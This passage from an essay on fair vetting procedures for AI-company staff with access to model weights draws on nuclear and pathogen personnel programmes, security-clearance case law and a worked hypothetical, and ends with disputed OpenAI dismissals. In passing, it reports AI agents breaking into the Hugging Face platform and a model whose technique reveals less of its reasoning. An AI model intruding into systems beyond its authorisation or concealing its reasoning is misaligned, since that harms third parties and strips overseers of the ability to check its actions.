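The last condition makes the others almost unnecessary, because an official can always report a loss of confidence. The rule on flashbacks is odd next to the Energy Department's. A person who took LSD once at 19 and never had a flashback can build nuclear weapons at 25 but can never be certified to load one onto an aircraft. The two departments may have reasons for the difference, but they can't both be right about when past use stops mattering.

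Pentagon figures for 1975 to 1990 show that the services decertified between about 2.5 and 5 per cent of the people in the programme each year. The programme shrank from roughly 120,000 people to 66,000 over that period, and even the lowest annual total was nearly 2,000. Hardly any of those decertified can have been potential saboteurs, so the military evidently accepted a very large number of false positives in guarding against sabotage. However, the programme also aims to prevent accidents, and a drunk technician near a warhead is dangerous even without intending harm.

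The routine work takes less time than one might expect. Whiteman Air Force Base's *AF improves its Personnel Reliability Program* reports that in 2012 the programme covered more than 12,000 Air Force personnel and took nearly 38,000 hours of work at the bases, or about three hours per person. That figure excludes the burden on the people covered, who have to report such things as a pending divorce.

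A commander can suspend someone for up to three months without starting decertification, and can extend the suspension three months at a time, to a maximum of one year. Decertification requires written reasons and a second official's approval, and it goes on the person's permanent record. A decertified person can return if the original reason no longer exists and the head of their service or agency approves. Returning after an alcohol use disorder requires intensive treatment, a year of aftercare and a favourable evaluation.

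The Pentagon has also made the programme less severe when damaging information about someone first arrives. Earlier guidance required commanders to decertify the person temporarily as soon as they received information that appeared disqualifying. GAO reports that the 2015 manual dropped this procedure. Commanders now have more room to check whether the information is true, but some people stay in their positions during the check.

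Vetting also affects who may work together. The manual lets commanders give people interim certification while an investigation is incomplete, but two people with interim status may not form a two-person team. An AI company could adopt almost the same rule. Two custodians with unresolved concerns should not approve each other's exports.

### Rules for the most dangerous pathogens

The US health department's rule *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2012) created a "Tier 1" for the pathogens and toxins whose deliberate misuse could do the most damage. Scientific advisers had recommended against a full national reliability programme three years earlier, and the rule instead required laboratories to assess their own staff.

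Access to a Tier 1 pathogen now depends on two checks, the first of which the government carries out. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments* prohibits access without official approval, which follows a security risk assessment by the Attorney General. By statute, a "restricted person" includes fugitives, unlawful drug users, and anyone under indictment for, or convicted of, a crime punishable by more than a year in prison. The term also covers anyone a court has ever committed to a mental institution, which few employers would be allowed to treat as an automatic bar.

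The laboratory carries out the second check. Section 73.11 of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires a security plan with procedures for assessing people before they get access and for as long as they have it, as does the parallel rule for agricultural pathogens. For the ongoing assessment, the Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Plan Guidance* suggests annual performance reviews, access reviews and criminal record checks. The regulation doesn't specify which debts or relationships should count, so two laboratories could reach different decisions about the same scientist.

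According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance*, a laboratory that discovers someone has become a restricted person must remove their access immediately and notify the government. Whether the person can return depends on why they lost access. A person whose indictment ends in acquittal is no longer restricted on that ground, but a conviction can bar someone permanently. If the laboratory removed the person because of its own assessment, its own procedures largely determine whether they can return.

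This arrangement is the closest of the three to what an AI company could adopt, because the employer judges each individual. But the laboratory makes that judgement after the Attorney General has checked the person's name against a published list of disqualifying facts. AI companies have neither the list nor the government check.

### What differs in AI work

Guards can weigh nuclear material and search for it, but copying model weights leaves the originals in place, so an AI company may not know that it has lost anything. This is a good reason to be stricter about access that allows someone to export weights than about most other kinds of access.

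Other differences are reasons for more restraint. The nuclear programmes consider drink, medication and stress largely because of the danger of an accident with a weapon, a concern that applies to few AI jobs beyond the on-call engineer's. The programmes also rely on medical records and government files that a private employer often can't lawfully demand. And the Air Force can draw on thousands of trained people to replace a missile technician, while an AI company may have only three people who understand a particular test.

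Someone who loses certification for nuclear duties usually loses all of those duties at once. An AI company can remove a single permission in seconds and restore it just as quickly, without affecting the person's other access, so it has less justification for full exclusion as a first step.

### Time limits and restoration

A restriction based on a temporary problem should have a review date. The military's three-month steps and one-year limit are a sensible starting point. At the end of the year, the company would have to restore access or openly decide that the exclusion is permanent. If a review is missed, access to weights should not return automatically, but the case should go to a senior manager within days.

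The employee also needs to know what would end the restriction. For Dana, the conditions could be three months of repayments, a counsellor's confirmation that she has stopped betting, and a conversation with her husband. As she meets them, the risk she poses gets closer to that of the colleague who would replace her, and the case for keeping her out weakens, however dangerous the model is.

Access can return in stages. A custodian might first handle tasks that don't move the weights, then take part in exports with a tested second approver, and only later regain any wider permissions she held. Follow-up checks should have their own end date, like the three years of testing in the Energy Department's programme. The company should protect her pay in the meantime, because cutting the salary of someone in debt would increase the pressure that led to the restriction.

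Even permanent exclusions should be reviewed occasionally, because people and systems change. A model that was the most dangerous in the world when the company barred someone from it may be unremarkable three years later.

The criteria can have an expiry date. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a rule published in May, was to take effect on 13 July 2026 unless it drew significant objections. It would make the Human Reliability Program regulation lapse five years after that date unless the department extended it. The rule was meant to cut regulation, not to protect employees, and letting vetting rules for nuclear explosives lapse by default seems reckless. But an AI company that had to re-examine its list of disqualifying conduct every few years might notice that one of its rules had barred several good people and never caught anyone dangerous.

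## What procedure the person is owed

Restricting Dana is fair only if the company has identified the right person and the right debt, and has correctly interpreted the box she left blank. A security team can be sure of all three and still be wrong. Dana knows more about her finances than anyone else, so hearing from her protects her and makes the decision more accurate.

### The parts of a fair procedure

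| Part | What the company does | Mistake it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Tells staff in advance which conduct can cost them access | Inventing a rule after seeing who broke it |
| Notice | States the allegation, with dates and the access at stake | A reply to the wrong accusation |
| Access to the evidence | Hands over the documents and statements | Reliance on outdated, false or misattributed records |
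| Chance to reply | Hears the person in writing and face to face | Missing an innocent explanation |
| Independent decision-maker | Gives the decision to someone outside the reporting line | A manager settling a score, or an investigator defending their own work |
| Standard of proof | States how sure the decision-maker must be | A threshold that moves with the employee's popularity |
| Written reasons | Records a finding on each allegation | A decision on overall impression |
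| Appeal | Has different people look at the case again | One person's error or bias |
| Later review | Reconsiders the case on a set date | An exclusion that outlasts its cause |

Most of these parts are worth little without the others. An employee can't usefully reply to a notice about "concerns over your judgement" if it doesn't specify what she did. An appeal achieves little if nobody wrote down the reasons for the original decision.

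An exclusion that could end a specialist's career calls for all nine protections, but a company doesn't need them all to withdraw a minor permission for a week. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case about welfare payments, the U.S. Supreme Court tied the amount of procedure to how severe the person's loss would be, weighed against the government's interest in acting without a hearing.

### William Greene and his unseen accusers

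Much of the American procedure for security clearances goes back to the case of William Greene, an engineer who had designed a rocket launcher for the Navy. He was vice president and general manager of a company that worked for the armed forces. In 1951 a military board moved to revoke his clearances because he had allegedly associated with Communists and visited Russian embassy officials between 1943 and 1947.

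Greene appeared before a review board in January 1952. He explained that the suspect people were friends of his former wife, and that he had gone to embassies to sell his company's products. The government called no witnesses. The board relied on confidential reports that Greene never saw, apparently without questioning the investigators who compiled them. It still cleared him for secret work.

In April 1953 the Secretary of the Navy overrode that result without a hearing and asked the company to exclude Greene from every site with classified Navy work. Under the manual for such requests, exclusion did not imply dismissal, but the company had no other work for its general manager, so it let him go. He got his next hearing a year later, when he was earning $4,700 a year as an architectural draftsman, down from $18,000. He waited almost three years for an explanation of the findings.

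The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Greene in *Greene v. McElroy* (1959). Chief Justice Warren wrote that when government action seriously injures someone and depends on disputed facts, "the evidence used to prove the Government's case must be disclosed to the individual". He considered this even more important for testimony than for documents, because a witness may misremember, lie or bear a grudge. But the Court held only that neither Congress nor the President had explicitly authorised the Defense Department to take away a person's job without letting him confront his accusers. It left open whether the Constitution would have allowed it.

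*Executive Order 10865* (Office of the Federal Register, 1960), issued by President Eisenhower that February, gives a contractor's employee a detailed statement of reasons, time to prepare, a lawyer, a personal appearance and a chance to cross-examine witnesses. A decision against the employee must include a finding on each allegation. The order also forbids any finding about the person's loyalty. That rule is worth copying, because an AI company can decide that someone should not export weights for now without calling them untrustworthy.

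The order allows exceptions for two kinds of witnesses the employee can't question: confidential intelligence informants, and people who cannot testify, because of illness for example, if their statements seem reliable and ignoring them would substantially harm national security. The employee then receives a summary, officials must take into account that nobody cross-examined the witness, and only the head of the department may decide against the employee, after personally reviewing the case. Requiring personal review discourages overuse of the exceptions, since a cabinet secretary has little time to read files. But a department head can also bypass the whole procedure by determining that it is incompatible with national security, which nobody can contest.

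The Court soon accepted an exclusion without a hearing. In *Cafeteria Workers v. McElroy* (1961), described in Annenberg Classroom's *Government Employment Can Be Denied Without Hearing*, a commander barred a cook from the military site where she worked because she did not meet security requirements. The Court found no violation of due process, noting that she could still work as a cook elsewhere, and her employer had offered her a job at another restaurant. Greene, however, had lost his whole profession, and a weights custodian is usually closer to his position than to the cook's.

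### *Egan*, and the rules since 1995

Thomas Egan was a labourer at a naval base in Washington state that repaired Trident submarines. The Navy denied him a clearance because he had been convicted of assault and of possessing a gun as a felon, had left two earlier gun convictions off a form, and had a history of drinking problems. Egan replied that he had already been punished for his crimes, had misread the form and had not had a problem with alcohol for three years. The Navy dismissed him because every job at the base was sensitive. It did so before its own appeals board had ruled on the clearance.

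In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of a security clearance denial. The board could check only whether Egan's job required a clearance, whether the Navy had denied him one, whether it had followed the proper procedure, and whether it could have moved him to a non-sensitive job. Justice Blackmun reasoned that people with expertise in protecting secrets should make clearance decisions because those decisions are predictions.

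The Department of Justice's *Reply Brief for the Petitioner* stressed that the appeals board existed to protect employees, not national security. That was a fair objection to giving the board the last word, but an agency that will be blamed for any leak is also biased, towards refusing clearance. In his dissent in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, Justice White argued that existing law already offered a procedure that protected secrets and still gave employees a hearing on the reasons for refusal. An AI company can give some protection to both secrets and employees by putting a security specialist and someone from outside security on the same panel.

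Lawyers often cite *Egan* for more than it decided. In *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, a memorandum for the Law Library of Congress, Fisher (2009) points out that the dispute was originally about what Congress had intended in a statute, and that the Court strayed into discussing presidential power. The case has little direct force for an AI company, because the deference it supports is to the government's judgement about its own secrets.

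*Executive Order 12968* (Clinton, 1995) promises "fair and equitable treatment" to the people the government trusts with classified information. ClearanceJobs (2020) lists the main rights of anyone who faces denial or revocation of a clearance: a written explanation, a chance to reply and request a review, and the underlying documents within 30 days of asking for them. The order also lets the person appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field, and appear in person before someone other than the investigators.

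People often lose the right to documents because they don't know that they have to request them, or how. Only a few agencies, such as the National Security Agency, send the evidence without being asked, and ClearanceJobs reports that many people without lawyers never request it or make an invalid request. A company can avoid this by sending the file with the notice.

### Disputes in 2025 and 2026

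Recent lawsuits concern whether the government must follow its own procedures and whether a court can make it. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to strip several people of their security clearances, including Mark Zaid, a national security lawyer. Law & Crime's *Whistleblower attorney targeted by Trump appears before DC Circuit* reports that Zaid's lawyer described a process with no notice, interview or possibility of appeal. A district judge ruled for Zaid in December 2025 and he got his clearance back, but the government appealed. In May 2026, in an appeal over executive orders against large law firms, a government lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that courts could not review a revocation even if the President's reason was race, religion or someone's refusal to pay a $1 million bribe, according to *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal* (Foretek, 2026).

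In June 2026 a federal judge in Florida dismissed a claim by Kelli-Ann Reilly, an FBI analyst for 26 years, whose clearance the bureau had suspended after she voiced doubts about the 2020 election. The judge called her allegations "profoundly troubling" in an opinion excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Plaintiff Can't Litigate Claim That "Security Clearance Process" Was Used* (2026). But the judge had no jurisdiction, because a binding precedent extended *Egan* beyond final decisions to suspensions and investigations.

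Intelligence officers dismissed over diversity-related assignments had more success challenging their dismissals. In July 2026 a divided federal appeals court upheld an order requiring the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to let them appeal (Lyskawa, 2026, *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal*). The government then asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Feds Seek Full 4th Circ. Review Of DEI Firings Row*.

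For an AI company, these disputes mainly show the danger of designing a procedure that the head of the company can suspend, because it gives the least protection when that person wants someone removed.

### How sure the decision-maker must be

Most civil courts require a claim to be more likely true than not, a standard called preponderance of the evidence. SEAD 4 instead resolves doubt against the applicant. The Court in *Egan* thought these standards were incompatible, because clearance decisions "should err, if they must, on the side of denials".

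In practice, the two can work together if they apply to different questions. When judges at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals hear contractors' cases, government lawyers must produce evidence for any fact the applicant disputes (*Executive Order 10865*, 1960). The applicant then has to persuade the judge that the proven facts no longer justify a refusal.

An AI company could divide the burden of proof similarly. It should have to show that the conduct more likely than not happened. If there is only a 40 per cent chance that Dana owes the money, the company should not find that she owes it, however dangerous the model is. The company should also have to prove how the conduct could lead to harm and any gap in its safeguards, because it holds the logs and sets the permissions. But only Dana can document whether she is still under pressure, and for access to model weights, the company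 can reasonably count any remaining doubt against her. It needs to warn her of this in the notice so that she knows to bring bank statements.

### Suspension before a hearing

A company can't always wait for a hearing before suspending someone's access. If it tells a custodian of model weights on Monday that it will discuss her access on Friday, and she intends to steal them, she has four days to do it. Because the company can restore access it suspended by mistake but can't undo the copying, a credible and specific concern is enough for a suspension, even when the evidence would not yet support a final decision.

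The employee should lose little in the meantime. In *Gilbert v. Homar* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a state university to suspend a campus policeman without pay or a prior hearing after his arrest on drug charges, but it expected a prompt hearing afterwards. The Court was stricter in *Goldberg*, requiring a hearing before officials cut off welfare payments, because the recipients needed the money to live while they waited. An employer can avoid most of this problem by continuing to pay the employee. Egan had limited duties during his investigation and full pay until his dismissal, whereas the FBI put Reilly on unpaid leave.

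Suspensions tend to drag on because the company already feels safe and has no reason to hurry. Several rules can keep up the pressure:

- Someone outside the investigating team approves the suspension and records the reason.
- The suspension covers only the permission that creates the danger.
- It has an end date, and only a more senior person can extend it, in writing and for a limited time.
- The company does not treat the suspension as a finding in later decisions.

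If the deadline passes without a decision on access to weights, the case should go to the board or the chief executive. The Defense Department in Greene's case had a programme to reimburse contractors' employees for wages lost during a temporary denial if they later got their clearance. An AI company could likewise make up any lost bonus or shares.

### Secret evidence in London and Prague

Suppose an intelligence agency tells the company that one of Dana's lenders works for a foreign government, on condition that she never learns of the tip. She then can't explain how she met him or show that the agency has confused him with someone else. If the company discloses the tip, it may expose a source and lose the agency's help. European courts have accepted secret evidence in cases much like this one.

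In 2006 the British Home Office suspended Kashif Tariq, an immigration officer, and withdrew his security clearance after police arrested his brother and a cousin over a suspected plot to blow up transatlantic airliners. Police released the brother without charge, but a court later convicted the cousin. Nobody suggested that Tariq had taken part. The Home Office told him in general terms that his relatives or their associates might try to influence him. He claimed racial and religious discrimination, and the Home Office wanted to defend itself partly with evidence that neither he nor his lawyer could see.

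In *Home Office v. Tariq* (2011), the UK Supreme Court allowed the government to defend an employment claim with secret evidence that the claimant could not see. A special advocate, a lawyer with a security clearance, could see the evidence and challenge it on Tariq's behalf. In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, had ruled that the government must tell people under control orders, which severely restricted their liberty, the gist of the case against them. The majority in *Tariq* held that an employment claim did not always require the same disclosure, because the claimant stood to lose money rather than his freedom. Lord Kerr, the only dissenter, thought that a person who doesn't know the case against him cannot answer it, whatever he stands to lose. The European Court of Human Rights rejected Tariq's complaint in 2018.

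In 2006 the Czech security authority revoked the clearance of Václav Regner, a senior defence ministry official, on the basis of an intelligence report, and told him only that he was a security risk. When he challenged the decision, Czech judges read the report, but he and his lawyer could not, and he had no special advocate. In *Regner v. Czech Republic* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found by ten votes to seven that the proceedings had been fair overall. The majority relied heavily on the judges' independence, their full access to the file and their power to order disclosure. It added that the Czech courts should ideally have explained, at least briefly, what the accusations were. By then a Czech court had convicted Regner of corruption offences connected with defence contracts, which perhaps made him an unsympathetic applicant, though the conviction came years after the revocation.

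Special advocates make it more likely that somebody tests the evidence. They can notice that a report relies on a single source, or argue that the government could safely release more. The main objection is that they generally can't discuss the secret material with the person they represent once they have read it. Tariq might have known why an informant disliked him, but his advocate could not ask him. In 2011 most of Britain's special advocates, who knew the system from working in it, told the government that closed proceedings were inherently unfair.

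A summary lets the employee answer directly. "We have information that a person who lent you money may have links to a foreign government" would let Dana name all her lenders and produce the loan agreements. But if she has only one lender, the summary identifies him, and a vaguer version might be useless to her. The best arrangement is probably to give her a summary and have an independent person read the full evidence. If the company can do neither, it should look for other evidence it can disclose, such as the loan's terms or Dana's access logs. If it finds none, it can narrow one of her permissions as a precaution, but shouldn't record that she did anything wrong.

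### California's disclosure law and counterintelligence checks

Private companies face a version of this problem before they suspect anybody. Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, told a hearing that China's intelligence service would now be looking at the companies that build the most advanced models (Defense One, 2026). A company that takes this warning seriously may want an outside firm to check applicants for foreign influence.

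California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) governs reports on a person's character, reputation and way of life. An employer that orders one must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing, get the person's written authorisation and let them request a copy. Tom Lyons, a former CIA officer, now works at the 2430 Group, which counters economic espionage. He told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these requirements can stop companies from running checks at all. In testimony quoted by Just Security, he objected that "a counterintelligence assessment is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate".

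Lyons appeared before the committee in April 2026. Macias (2026) reports that senators also heard about a Google engineer who had stolen AI secrets for China, and Toner (2026) gives the title of the 22 April hearing as "Stealth Stealing". Lyons's point is serious because a real agent who obtained the report would learn which of his contacts had attracted attention and could warn them or invent a better story.

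However, the law gives employers more discretion than this suggests. Its rules on advance notice and consent do not apply when an employer orders a report because it suspects the person of wrongdoing. An agency can also withhold the names of some of the people it interviewed. The conflict is therefore greatest for routine checks on people whom nobody suspects, nearly all of whom are innocent.

A copy of the report is most useful to an innocent applicant. Suppose an engineer called Wei Zhang shares his name with a man who worked at a Chinese military laboratory. An outside firm might confuse the two, and the engineer could correct the mistake in five minutes with an old payslip. If nobody shows him the report, he loses the job without learning why, and the next company may buy the same report.

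Just Security describes two ways around the problem. The federal government could help with vetting, as NSPM-11 envisages, and give the company only a recommendation. Or Congress could override ICRAA's procedural requirements for a defined set of sensitive AI roles and leave the rest of the law alone.

Each option would weaken the employee's protections. Federal help could leave him, like Regner, with a recommendation against him that gives no reasons, and perhaps no judge able to read the file. American courts might refuse to review the reasons behind it. National Law Review's *Security-Clearance Decisions and Employment Claims in the Space and Defense Sectors* describes a 2022 case in which the CIA stopped processing a man for an assignment after a psychological evaluation. The agency said this was not a formal clearance denial, but the court treated the evaluation as a protected security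 judgement and dismissed his discrimination claim. With narrow preemption, the employee might not know that anyone had checked him, and couldn't correct the report.

Congress or the agencies could give the applicant other protections in return for his right to a copy. A law that removes that right could require a summary of the facts, without the analysis or the names of sources, and let a cleared independent reviewer read the rest. The summary would have to include enough biographical detail for Wei Zhang to see that the company had confused him with someone else. Without such protections, preemption would solve the company's problem only by removing a right from the applicant.

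### What the Constitution does not do

Greene could invoke due process because the Navy had excluded him, and the constitutional guarantee binds governments. If Anthropic or OpenAI decides on its own to withdraw someone's access, it owes that person only the procedure that a statute, a contract or its own policy provides. Many American employees may therefore be owed no procedure.

Government money or regulation does not usually change this. In *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a private school's dismissal of several staff was not government action, even though the school got nearly all its income from public funds. A defence contract would therefore probably not turn an AI company's internal decisions into government action.

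The Constitution does apply when a government agency orders the exclusion, even if a private company carries it out, so an employee in Greene's position could challenge the agency. A challenge would be harder if the agency only made a recommendation that the company was free to ignore. Courts ask whether the government coerced the decision or encouraged it so strongly that it became the government's own. An employee would have a good argument if the company had never rejected a recommendation.

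Preemption might also make the companies' checks subject to the Constitution. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules allowed but did not require railways to carry out certain drug tests. The Supreme Court still treated the tests as government searches, partly because the rules overrode conflicting state laws and entitled the government to the results. If Congress overrode ICRAA so that AI companies could run counterintelligence checks and share them with federal agencies, employees could argue that the same reasoning applied. Even if they succeeded, *Egan* might prevent a court from reviewing the security judgement itself.

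For most staff, then, the main protection is a written policy that the company has to follow. In *Vitarelli v. Seaton* (1959), the Supreme Court held that a government department could have dismissed a man without giving any reason, but had to follow its own rules once it dismissed him on security grounds. That ruling does not bind private employers, but a company can bind itself in much the same way by writing the procedure into its employment contracts.

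### Accusers who need confidentiality

People who report private conduct often have reason to be afraid. A wife who reports her husband's violence may be in danger if he learns what she said. A junior engineer who reports a senior colleague's threats may fear for his career. But if the company promises to keep every name secret, a jealous former partner can end someone's access with one email.

The company should ask an accuser what they fear before it decides what to disclose. Sometimes keeping the accuser's name from the employee's team is enough. If the name must also be kept from the employee, an independent person should interview the accuser, ask about any history between the two, and put the employee's questions to the accuser. Executive Order 10865 allows cross-examination through written questions, which would spare an assault victim from facing their attacker.

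An employee can often guess who a witness is from the details of the statement. If Tom, the invented evaluator with a conviction for sexual assault, allegedly made a threat in the kitchen, only one other person may have been there. The company may then have to choose between protecting the witness and using the statement, though it can often avoid this choice by finding independent evidence, such as a court order or a message to someone else. A statement that the employee can't test should not be the only basis for a lasting exclusion, but it can justify a short suspension while the company looks for more evidence.

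### Dana's case, step by step

Dana is a weights custodian who can export files alone. The company has found the court judgment over her gambling debt, and a colleague has reported in confidence that she asked him for a loan. All the time limits below are invented.

1. **Day 0.** An investigator confirms that the name, address and date of birth on the judgment match Dana's. A senior manager outside the security team suspends her right to export weights. She keeps her salary and other access.
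2. **Day 1.** Dana receives a written notice. It mentions the judgment, the blank box on her disclosure form and the published rule on concealed debts, and names the people who will decide. Her own manager learns only that one permission is unavailable.
3. **Day 3.** The company sends her the judgment, her form, a list of her permissions and a summary of the colleague's report, which states that she tried to borrow money at work but omits the date and his name.
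4. **Day 14.** Dana replies in writing and then in person, with a lawyer. She brings statements for every loan, says she stopped betting six weeks ago and has told her husband, and admits asking for the loan. She thought the box covered only business debts.
5. **Day 20.** Three people decide: a security engineer from another team, a senior employee from outside security and an external lawyer. They find the debt proved. They also find it more likely than not that she understood the box, because the form gave gambling loans as an example. Six weeks without betting is too short to remove their doubt about continuing pressure. They confirm from the system settings that no second person would have to approve an export.
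6. **Day 22.** Dana receives a decision with a finding on each point. It bars her from exports for three months, the mildest measure the panel thinks will work, and lists what she must do to get the permission back. It makes no finding about her loyalty.
7. **Day 36.** This is her deadline to appeal. Two people who played no part in the decision then have fifteen days to decide, and they can consider new evidence. The restriction stays in place meanwhile.
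8. **Three months after the decision.** The panel reviews her repayments and any further evidence that she has stopped betting. The finding about the box stays on file for two years, with her explanation next to it.

If the panel misses day 30, a member of the company's board must either demand a decision within a week or extend the suspension once, for no more than 30 days, with written reasons. Police might ask the company to delay the notice so they can watch for a buyer. The board member could agree to a short delay, since Dana can no longer export anything, but would have to set a date for telling her.

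She might also have a good answer. If the judgment came from identity theft and she left the box blank because she owed nothing, the company should restore her permission the same day. It should also remove the allegation from her file and send a correction to everyone it told, including any outside firm that might repeat the mistake to her next employer.

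## When a conduct charge hides another motive

Dana's procedure is designed for a company that wants to know whether she is a risk. Suppose instead that she had told the board a month earlier that the controls on exporting weights were a sham, and that the executive she embarrassed then asked the security team to look into her finances. The debt would be just as real, but if she had kept quiet, the company might never have found it, or might have sent her to a debt adviser.

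A pretext is a stated reason that hides the real one. The stated reason may be true, so proving that an employee has a debt isn't enough to show that the company acted because of it. That also requires evidence that the company would have done the same to an employee with the same debt who had criticised nobody.

### Why conduct rules are easy to misuse

When rules are broad, nearly everyone has broken one. If a company has twenty rules about private life and handling information, and a tenth of the staff have broken each one, about 88 per cent of them have broken at least one, assuming the breaches are unrelated. Robert Jackson, then US Attorney General, warned prosecutors in 1940 about the same problem in criminal law, which had so many offences that a prosecutor could pick a person first and then find something to charge.

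A security team also chooses whom to investigate, and colleagues rarely learn what it found or what it overlooked in someone else. An excluded employee who suspects unfair treatment may therefore have no similar case to compare with hers.

OpenAI has made a similar complaint about Apple, which has sued it over alleged theft of trade secrets. According to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it*, OpenAI claims that Apple encourages staff to use personal devices and accounts for work, then obstructs an orderly separation when they leave, so that it can accuse "virtually any departing employee" of theft. Apple denies the counterclaims and says its case concerns deliberate stealing.

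### Timing, comparison and shifting reasons

American courts' usual test for pretext comes from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). The aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas had laid off Percy Green, a Black mechanic and civil rights activist. He then took part in an illegal "stall-in" that blocked roads to its plant, and the company cited this when it refused to rehire him. The Supreme Court accepted the protest as a legitimate reason but held that Green must have a chance to show it was a pretext. It suggested asking whether the company had kept or rehired white workers who had done comparable things. Green lost when the case went back to the lower courts.

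Comparing how staff were treated for the same conduct usually gives the best evidence of another motive, but the staff compared must pose similar risks. A custodian and a press officer with the same debt pose different risks, so treating them differently proves little about motive.

The timing of an investigation is easy to establish but can mislead. An investigation that starts a week after a complaint looks suspicious, but a leak or a failed audit that same week may have prompted it. Changes in an employer's stated reasons are also suspicious, because someone who acted for a particular reason can normally name it from the start. However, investigators sometimes find more evidence as they go, and lawyers often advise companies to say as little as possible.

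### Leopold Aschenbrenner and the board memo

Two disputed dismissals at OpenAI show how hard these signs are to interpret. Both concerned conduct at work rather than private life, and in both OpenAI cited the handling of confidential information.

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. The dismissals followed an internal investigation, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, which cited The Information. Aschenbrenner worked on superalignment, the problem of controlling AI systems more capable than people. He later gave his account to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

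Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarises that interview. Aschenbrenner had written a memo calling OpenAI's protection of its model weights and key algorithmic secrets "egregiously insufficient". After a major security incident, he shared it with a couple of board members, and the personnel department gave him a formal warning. The blogger thezvi adds in *OpenAI #8* that the department called his concern about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive.

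Several months later OpenAI dismissed him over a document on safety and security that he had sent to outside researchers. He says he had removed anything sensitive, and that sharing such documents was normal at the time. The company objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most work) by 2027 or 2028, which he says was already public. By his account, OpenAI told him that it fired him rather than warning him because of the memo. A company lawyer had also asked him whether he and his team were loyal to the company.

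OpenAI did not respond to *Transformer*. A spokeswoman told *The New York Times* in July 2024 that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure and that the company disagreed with his description of its security.

If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, the evidence of another motive is much stronger than suspicious timing, because OpenAI itself named the memo as a reason. But the account is his own, and the public has not seen the document or the warning. He may also have shared something he should not have. In that case, OpenAI had a real ground for discipline but also treated a warning to the board as an aggravating factor, which would deter others from reporting weak security.

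### The three safety researchers

On 1 September 2026 The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's newest model, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI opened a leak investigation. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Hindustan Times, says OpenAI's security team called in Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Investigators suspected that the leak had come through Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, and found that some of the three had set their Signal chats with him to disappear. About a week later OpenAI dismissed all three.

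Balesni, Korbak and Wang had been among OpenAI's more outspoken staff. Balesni wanted AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had asked to examine how its AI agents broke into the Hugging Face platform in July. Wang had signed a letter calling for slower AI development. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* reports that in September Balesni posted that AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill everyone, and Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did.

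OpenAI said on 1 October that the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct. In a 9 October statement, which appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company cited a breach "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published" and denied firing them for speaking out. It has not said publicly what the breach was.

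The researchers deny ever sharing confidential information with outsiders, and Greenblatt denies being the leak's source. Korbak says that communicating with METR was his job, and that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he did it. Balesni says he had OpenAI's permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets first. Wang says the company cited her repeated access to an executive's email. She had asked it to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman later told the *Journal* that the access itself was not the problem, and that Signal was unapproved but using it was not the sole reason for the dismissals.

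OpenAI's concern was plausible. A model's internal design is worth a great deal to competitors. Anthropic has agreed to give METR's staff access much like an employee's, but it still forbids its own staff to share model architectures with them. Disappearing messages also prevent an investigator from checking what two people said to each other. Korbak correctly replies that such messages are ordinary security practice in Silicon Valley. OpenAI could settle part of the dispute by saying whether it kept other employees who used disappearing messages with outsiders.

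The timing is suspicious, but the leak concerned the subject on which Korbak and Balesni were campaigning. An honest investigator and a vindictive one would both start with people who knew about Astra's hidden reasoning and objected to it. OpenAI's reasons have not clearly contradicted one another either, because "mishandling sensitive information" is broad enough to cover a Signal chat, an email and much else. thezvi suggests in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that Aschenbrenner's case may have influenced this one, since the explicit reason he says he received made OpenAI look worse.

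A flawed investigation, rather than pretext or serious misconduct, could also explain the firings. In The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Balesni says part of him wishes it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". The public evidence doesn't rule out any of the three explanations.

The search reached into private life because the phones were personal. California restricts employers from asking for employees' personal messages, except for content reasonably believed to be relevant to a misconduct investigation. An employer searching a phone for a leak may also find evidence of an affair or a debt, and could later use it as a separate charge. The employer should agree on the scope of such a search in writing and record nothing outside it.

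Twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar sent OpenAI a letter about the case, dated 29 October. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether the company had dismissed others for raising safety concerns. They asked for answers by 13 November and for a promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information.

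### Protections for people who raise concerns

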